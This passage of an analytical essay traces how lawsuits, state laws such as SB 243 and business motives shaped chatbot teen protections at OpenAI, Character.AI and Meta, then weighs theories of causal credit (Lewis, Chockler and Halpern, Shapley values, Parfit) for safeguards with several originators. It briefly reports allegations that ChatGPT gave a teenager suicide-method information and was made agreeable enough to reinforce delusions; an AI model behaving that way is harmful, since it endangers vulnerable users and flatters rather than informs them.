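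Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) noted that when OpenAI promised parental controls, Character.AI had introduced "similar parental controls" five months earlier. Character.AI's head of trust and safety had said in December 2024 that parental controls were under development, according to Gülen's *Character.AI makes long-delayed safety updates after tragic allegations* (2024).

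But families had sued Character.AI ten months before the Raines sued OpenAI, so Character.AI may have acted earlier only because it came under pressure earlier. OpenAI was ahead on age checks, announcing age prediction six weeks before Character.AI announced its own checks.

OpenAI could easily have learned from Parental Insights, which was public, but its own tool has little in common with it. If OpenAI copied anything, it was more likely the account linking and time limits that parents already knew from games and social media.

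### What SB 243 required

Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* credits California with the first protections designed for minors, but it mentions an earlier New York law. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) is therefore not quite right to call California's SB 243 the first federal or state law on companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs.

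The law (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) requires every operator to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and referring users at risk to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that the chatbot is an AI, remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

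The law requires neither parental controls nor age checks, so their design cannot have come from it. Some of what it does require already existed. Character.AI, one of the law's main targets, had introduced a crisis message in October 2024, and then a reminder after one hour of chatting, described in TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. The law allows three hours before a reminder. ChatGPT also suggested breaks and crisis lines before the bill passed.

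SB 243 could have influenced companies before it became law, because the bill had been public since January. But its extra duties apply only to users a company "knows" are minors, which gave companies a reason to avoid learning their users' ages. OpenAI probably owes those duties to each minor that age prediction identifies, so age prediction would have been a strange response if SB 243 had been the main pressure.

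The legislature's main contribution was to bind companies that no family had sued and to make it expensive for the companies that had been sued to drop their protections for minors.

### What the families' lawsuits explain

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025 at age 16. His parents say that ChatGPT gave him information about methods. Many news reports, including Yu (2025), *OpenAI announces ChatGPT parental controls following family's lawsuit*, tied OpenAI's parental controls to their lawsuit.

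The timing supports this explanation better than either of the others. If OpenAI had been equally likely to promise parental controls on any day of 2025, the chance of it doing so on the day the suit became news was about 1 in 365. The company came close to admitting the connection in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which says that OpenAI had planned to write about the subject later, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" made it important to share more now.

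It is less clear whether the suit caused the work or only the announcement. A week after the suit, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) said that the company had begun building tools for families "earlier this year". No public document from before the suit confirms this, and a defendant has an obvious reason to say it. The launch came only 34 days after the first promise, while Character.AI had needed five months from its first lawsuit, which might suggest that OpenAI had a head start. But OpenAI is a much larger company and could evidently work fast. Its list of 2 September did not include quiet hours. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) presented them as a new control on 16 September, and parents could use them 13 days later.

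Character.AI's first response is ambiguous in the same way. According to eWeek, it announced new safeguards on the day it was sued, so it must have prepared them beforehand. The company already knew about the death of Sewell Setzer, the 14-year-old whose family brought the case, and may have expected a suit. When it banned open-ended chats a year later, its announcement mentioned news reports and regulators but none of the lawsuits, as Futurism's *Scratch That* pointed out. This omission is weak evidence about its motives, because companies seldom credit the people who are suing them.

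Some of the pressure from regulators also began with a family's lawsuit. Illinois and several other states began investigating Character.AI after the Setzer case, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

This explanation fits Meta poorly, though. Its trouble in August 2025 came from leaked guidelines, not a death. Even if no family had sued anyone, Meta would still have faced the attorneys general and probably the FTC.

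### Different answers to the same pressure

Litigation and regulation explain why the companies acted within months of one another, but not why one banned what another only adjusted. Differences between their businesses explain some of this. Many teenagers use ChatGPT for schoolwork, so a ban would have taken away something useful. Character.AI sold chatbots for entertainment, but its chief executive said that for teenagers "chatbots are not the way for entertainment". The company had faced lawsuits the longest and had described itself as a small team, so another case could hurt it more. Anthropic, which also received the attorneys general's letter, already limited Claude to adults and had less to change.

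OpenAI also had a commercial reason to sort users by age. Babu (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* that the company expected to launch an "adult mode" with mature content for people who had verified their age. It could hardly do that without a way to keep children out, so it might well have built age prediction without any lawsuit, though probably not on the same schedule.

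OpenAI's advisers may have influenced the details. The company consulted Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates entertainment for families, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general were then reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure itself as a business, which gave them leverage over OpenAI that they did not have over Character.AI or Meta. Common Sense Media could in principle be a shared source for OpenAI and Character.AI, since it also studied the risks of Character.AI. But the campaign group ParentsTogether describes that research as a warning about the service, not as help in designing its controls.

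### More lawsuits and stricter laws

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and eight more followed on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence (Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

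*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states behind eight suits filed in one day coordinated, used the same lawyers and submitted complaints with long identical passages. By Galton's reasoning, the eight suits count as little more than one independent judgement.

The October suits came too late to explain the protections described so far, or ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August. It automatically includes anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announces new alerts to parents about eating disorders and says that the chatbot should not use romantic language or imply that it has feelings. Florida's suit and events at Meta may have hastened the launch. Meta agreed that month to a large settlement with states over teenagers' use of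 social media, and a New Mexico court ordered it to overhaul its protections for teenagers, including those for AI chatbots (TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*).

The eight states suing OpenAI want court-ordered safeguards as well as penalties, so a court could still force the company to adopt safeguards (Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026)).

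SB 243 has been in force since January 2026. California dealt with its main weakness on 10 September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, apparently after Adam Raine. The new law requires operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). OpenAI had announced much the same rule for doubtful cases a year earlier. The legislators could have taken it from OpenAI, but it is also the obvious way to treat users of unknown age, so they could have arrived at it independently.

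New York's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans 12 categories of chatbot features for minors, including pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm. Companies must offer several ways to check age, including at least one that does not require a government document (LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

Character.AI's maker was bankrupt by then. On the day of the eight lawsuits, 40 attorneys general asked that any sale of the company include protections for children. They warned that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them.

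## How credit divides when several actors would have acted

A company that publishes a safeguard seems to deserve less credit if two competitors were about to publish the same thing. In this counterfactual reasoning, an actor's impact is the difference between the actual world and the world without that actor, and that difference is small if someone else would soon have done the same.

Taken literally, the rule that people get credit only for what would not have happened without them leads to strange results. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, applies it to calculus. Newton and Leibniz would each have invented calculus without the other, so each man's impact is zero even though calculus was invented. Wrongdoers could use the same reasoning as an excuse. Sempere imagines ten people who each copy OpenAI's GPT-2 and release it freely, in a world where the first copy does all the damage. Each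 of the ten can truthfully say that the damage would have happened anyway.

### Two rocks and one bottle

An outcome is overdetermined when several causes each suffice for it, so that it would still happen if any one of them were removed. In *Causation as Influence*, David Lewis (2000) reserves the term "overdetermined" for ties, where each cause has an equal claim. If two rocks hit a bottle together and either would have broken it, we might call both throws causes, or only their combination, but we can't call one throw a cause and not the other.

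In pre-emption, by contrast, one potential cause takes effect before the other can. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's shatters it just before Billy's arrives. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy's had not, yet Suzy plainly broke it and Billy did not.

Lewis had defended a counterfactual theory of causation since 1973, but he had to revise it to handle cases like this. Under his later theory, causation depends on whether changing how, when or whether the cause happened would have changed how, when or whether the effect did. If Suzy had thrown sooner, or aimed at the neck of the bottle, the bottle would have shattered sooner or differently. The same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference.

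One organisation usually publishes a safeguard before the others. A competitor with an unfinished draft at that moment is in Billy's position, except that Billy has no bottle left to break, while the competitor can still finish its draft and protect its own users. On Lewis's account, the first organisation caused the safeguard to appear when and as it did, even if the competitor would have published a month later.

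Lewis also borrows an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A neuroscientist wants Jones to behave in a certain way and is ready to manipulate his brain if he is about to do anything else. Jones does what she wants without interference. His behaviour would have been the same whatever state his brain had started in, but he is still responsible for it. By the same reasoning, a competitor that stands ready but never acts does not take away the first company's responsibility for its safeguard, though this leaves open how much difference the company's action made.

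### Degrees of responsibility

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, tried to put a number on responsibility. They started from a definition of cause that Halpern had developed with Judea Pearl. Roughly, A is a cause of B if B would depend on A in some altered version of the circumstances, provided that the alteration does not interfere with the way A actually led to B. If N is the smallest number of changes that would make B depend on A, then A's degree of responsibility is

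1/(N + 1)

Anything that is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five other voters have to switch sides before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six voters in the majority has a degree of 1. If three companies would each have produced a safeguard alone, two have to drop out before the third becomes decisive, so each has a degree of 1/3.

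The degrees measure how close each actor came to being decisive. They do not have to add up to 1, as the 6–5 vote shows. Chockler (2016) writes in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility.

The answer depends on how detailed the description of events is. If it records only that Suzy and Billy both threw, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If it also records whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's degree falls to 0. Halpern and Pearl reach that result by considering a situation in which Suzy does not throw and Billy's accurate rock somehow misses. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) objects that the miss is not any agent's choice, and holds the two children equally responsible.

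For safeguards, the dispute is over whether a company that did the work but published second deserves equal credit. Halpern and Pearl's verdict fits better if credit is for producing the version everyone else learned from, but equal treatment is fairer if credit is for what the companies were willing and able to do.

Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility because blame depends on what people knew. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10, which is his expected responsibility given what he knew when he fired.

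The same average applies to credit. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that nobody else is working on a safeguard and a 50% chance that two others will also produce it. Its expected degree of responsibility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/3, or 2/3. A company that takes on a danger that seems neglected can reasonably claim that much credit, even if it later learns that two competitors were secretly doing the same work.

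American courts often do not divide responsibility in this way. Chockler and Halpern cite a standard principle of injury law that a wrongdoer is no less responsible because someone else also caused the harm. A similar rule would let each independent originator claim full credit. That may work for awarding prizes, but it would not help estimate what would have happened without one of them.

### How much one actor changes the odds

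Suppose three companies each have an independent 50% chance of producing a safeguard. The chance that all three fail is 0.5³, or 12.5%, so the chance that the safeguard appears is 87.5%. With only two companies, it would be 75%. Each company therefore adds 12.5 percentage points, compared with the 50 it would add if it were the only one.

That is the estimate before anyone has acted. If we already know that a particular company produced the safeguard, we should subtract from 100% the 75% chance that at least one of the others would have produced it, which makes the company's contribution 25 percentage points.

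A common pressure changes this result. Suppose a lawsuit has a 50% chance of succeeding, and all three companies adopt the safeguard if it succeeds and none do if it fails. Each company still has a 50% chance of acting. But the chance that at least one acts is now also 50%, and it stays 50% if one or two of the companies are removed.

The two extra companies don't serve as backups either, because they fail to act exactly when the first one does. A fourth company with a 50% chance of acting regardless of the lawsuit would raise the chance of the safeguard from 50% to 75%. When the same pressure moves most actors, an actor that might have acted without it contributes the most.

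### How much sooner the safeguard arrives

Even if someone was bound to produce a safeguard eventually, the first company to do so may have made it arrive sooner. Suppose one company alone would take two years on average, a constant rate of 0.5 safeguards a year, and all the others together would take one year, a constant rate of 1.0. With all of them working, the expected wait is 1/(0.5 + 1.0) of a year, or 8 months. Without the company it is 12 months, so the company shortens the expected wait by 4 months.

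The estimate also depends on whether we know who came first. The company has a one-in-three chance of coming first (0.5/1.5). If it does, the others would have needed another 12 months on average, because with a constant rate the time they have already spent does not bring them any closer. Otherwise it saves no time, so its expected saving is a third of 12 months, which is the original 4. If these rates are right, a company known to have come first can therefore claim to have saved a year on average.

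The value of the time saved depends on when a dangerous model appears. If it appears in six months, the chance that no safeguard is ready is 47% with the company (e^(−0.75)) and 61% without it (e^(−0.5)). If it is ten years away, the 4 months hardly matter.

A public scandal can shrink the company's contribution by making everyone work faster. If all the rates rise tenfold, the expected wait is 0.8 months with the company and 1.2 months without it, a difference of about 12 days. Being first in the weeks after a scandal is therefore usually a smaller achievement than being first when nobody else is worried.

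### Dividing the whole

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a method that, unlike these measures, divides a fixed amount of credit among the people who earned it. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, imagines the players joining a group one at a time, with every order equally likely. Each player receives whatever they add to the players who came before. A player's value is the average of these amounts over all the orders, and the players' values always add up to the total.

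If any one of three actors could produce a safeguard alone, whoever joins first adds the whole safeguard and the other two add nothing. Each actor is first in a third of the possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit. In Sempere's example of the GPT-2 copies, each of the ten people is likewise responsible for a tenth of the damage.

In another case, A can produce the safeguard alone, but B and C can produce it only together. The three can join in six possible orders. In four of them, A joins first or second and adds the whole safeguard, because neither B nor C can produce it alone. In the other two, A joins last, after B and C have already produced it, and the credit goes to whichever of them joined second. A therefore gets 4/6, or two thirds, of the credit, and B and C get one sixth each.

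| Situation | Effect of removing one actor | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three suffices alone | None | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |
| A suffices alone, B and C only together | None | 1/2 each | 2/3 for A, 1/6 each for B and C |
| All three are needed | No safeguard | 1 each | 1/3 each |

In the middle row, A, B and C have equal degrees of responsibility because each becomes decisive after a single change. A becomes decisive if either B or C drops out, and B and C each become decisive if A drops out.

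One weakness of Shapley values is that they give three indispensable actors the same shares as three redundant ones, as the top and bottom rows show. The same problem arises with unequal shares. In an example of Shapley's, one trader owns a right glove, two others own a left glove each, and a pair sells for a dollar. The owner of the right glove gets about 67 cents and the others about 17 cents each, the same split as between A, B and C. But nobody can make a pair without the right glove, whereas B and C could have managed without A. We therefore can't tell from a share of two thirds whether an actor was replaceable.

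*Graded causation and moral responsibility* argues that a theory of degrees of causation can usually satisfy a criterion based on necessity or one based on sufficiency, but not both, and recommends choosing between them according to what the measure is for. Justice Everywhere's *Causation Doesn’t Come in Degrees* goes further. It argues that if one ingredient makes a large but unnecessary contribution and another makes a small but necessary one, it is meaningless to ask which is more of a cause. On this view, causes combine to produce an outcome, and any percentages of credit reflect a decision about how to reward people rather than a fact about what they did.

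### Looking back and deciding what to do

Sempere wants people to use Shapley values for decisions as well. Suppose Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to give. They can jointly fund a project that needs both gifts and is worth 15 units of benefit, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. If both maximise their counterfactual impact, they choose the joint project, because each can claim all 15 units. Each person's Shapley value for the joint project is only 7.5, so if they maximised Shapley value instead, they would choose the separate projects and produce 20 units in total.

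Two puzzles by the philosopher Derek Parfit, described in Philosophy Now, challenge the idea of dividing credit equally. In the first, four people are about to save 100 lives and need no help. A fifth who joined them could claim an equal share of 20 lives but would not save anyone extra, and should instead save a smaller number elsewhere. In the second, all four people are needed to save 100 lives, but one of them could save 50 others alone. That is more than the rescuer's equal share of 25, but the 100 will die if the rescuer leaves.

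The examples conflict because Parfit's rescuer knows what the others will do, while Alice and Bob are both still free to choose. If Bob had already given to the joint project, Alice should join him, since her gift would add 15 units there and only 10 elsewhere. A foundation that wants to support work on a safeguard should therefore ask what other funders have already committed to, not how historians will divide the credit.

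Parfit had argued that we must sometimes consider the effects of what we do together. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, he wrote instead that we never need to.

Friedenberg and Halpern's *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) gives a reason to consider the group as a whole, at least when judging the past. A hundred fishermen share a lake, and all the fish will die if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects ten others to overfish, so each does too. Judged separately, each is almost blameless, although together they killed all the fish. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore work out the whole group's blame first, then divide it among the members using Shapley values. The group's blame depends on how hard it would have been to coordinate, so it would be slight if, for example, no two fishermen spoke the same language.

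### In defence of originators

A first version can affect the content of later versions as well as their timing. Clancy suspects that other people would rediscover an important idea much more reliably than its details. Without California, New York and Illinois would probably still have required companies to report AI incidents, but they would not have written the same definition of an incident. California therefore influenced their laws in Lewis's sense. Such influence isn't always to the originator's credit, because followers can copy a definition's gaps along with its wording.

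The first actor may also bear costs that later ones avoid. OpenAI faced accusations of a publicity stunt when it withheld GPT-2, and the groups that followed could point to its example. Friedenberg and Halpern include cost in their formula for blame, which for one person is

blame = δ × (N − c)/N

Here δ is how much a different action would have reduced the chance of harm, c is the extra cost of that action, and N, a number larger than any of the costs, sets how much cost reduces blame. Suppose N is 100 and acting would have reduced the chance of harm by 50 percentage points. Someone who failed to act has a blame of 0.45 if acting would have cost 10, but only 0.10 if it would have cost 80.

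The formula covers only blame, but it seems reasonable to extend it to praise. If we excuse people for doing nothing when acting would require a large sacrifice, those who act anyway deserve extra praise. That praise is for the sacrifice, which does not make the actor any less replaceable. Any estimate of the sacrifice should also account for what the first company may gain, such as publicity, customers or influence over later rules.

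Another defence is that a proposal may have no effect until someone repeats it, as Merton observed of scientific findings. If each announcement independently has a 30% chance of attracting notice, there is a 66% chance that at least one of three will. But this argument supports crediting those who repeat a proposal at least as much as the person who made it first. If legislators will act only after hearing the same idea from three organisations, all three are necessary, and the third has as good a claim to credit as the first.

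### When people create the pressure

A common pressure makes each company that responds to it more replaceable, and some of the credit may belong to the people who created the pressure, such as the families who sued chatbot companies or the researchers who documented bias in facial analysis software.

In Sempere's example, a charity creates a job that any of three applicants could do equally well. If the four are placed in random order, the charity adds the full value of the job unless it comes first, so it gets 75% of the credit and each applicant gets about 8.3%. Similarly, if a safeguard required a lawsuit and any of three companies could then have supplied the safeguard, the family that sued would get 75%.

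But the lawsuit may have been replaceable too. Suppose either of two families could have brought it, and any of three companies could have responded. The safeguard then needs at least one family and one company. If the five join in a random order, a family completes the pair whenever a company joins first, which happens three times in five. The families therefore get 60% of the credit between them, or 30% each, and each company gets about 13%. If the companies might have acted without any lawsuit, the families' share is smaller still.

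A more serious problem is that people also create pressure by doing harm. Lewis discusses a contest in which Black's move forces Red to make a countermove that wins Red the game, and he considers Black's move a cause of Red's victory. A company whose chatbot harms a child may likewise be a cause of the protections that follow. It might even get 75% of the value in a calculation like Sempere's, although nobody would praise it for its part in bringing them about.

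So credit must depend on more than causation. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions out of their definitions, and say that moral judgements need them. Adam Raine's family sued OpenAI after his death and asked the court to order age verification. They therefore have a claim to some of the credit for OpenAI's age checks that a company responsible for a scandal would not have. People who sued only for compensation would have a weaker claim, even if their lawsuit had the same effect.

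### Whether the safeguard was inevitable, and whether it works

A safeguard isn't inevitable just because no single company was needed to produce it. In the lawsuit example, if the lawsuit succeeds, three companies adopt the same safeguard within weeks, and an observer may conclude that nothing could have stopped it. But half the time the lawsuit fails and no company acts. Those cases leave no adoptions to study, so the history of safeguards includes mostly the cases in which the pressure arrived.

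Actors can matter a great deal together even when each one makes little difference alone. In the example of three independent companies, removing one lowers the chance of the safeguard by 12.5 percentage points, but removing all three lowers it by 87.5 points. If every company relied on the other two and did nothing, there would be no safeguard, just as the lake lost its fish because each fisherman thought his own catch made no difference.

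Having several originators also doesn't show that a safeguard works. A Shapley value is one actor's share of a total benefit, which we have to measure separately. If a text watermark prevents 900 cases of cheating a year and its three inventors were interchangeable, each gets credit for 300. That credit could fall to zero if students can remove the watermark by asking another model to rewrite their essays.
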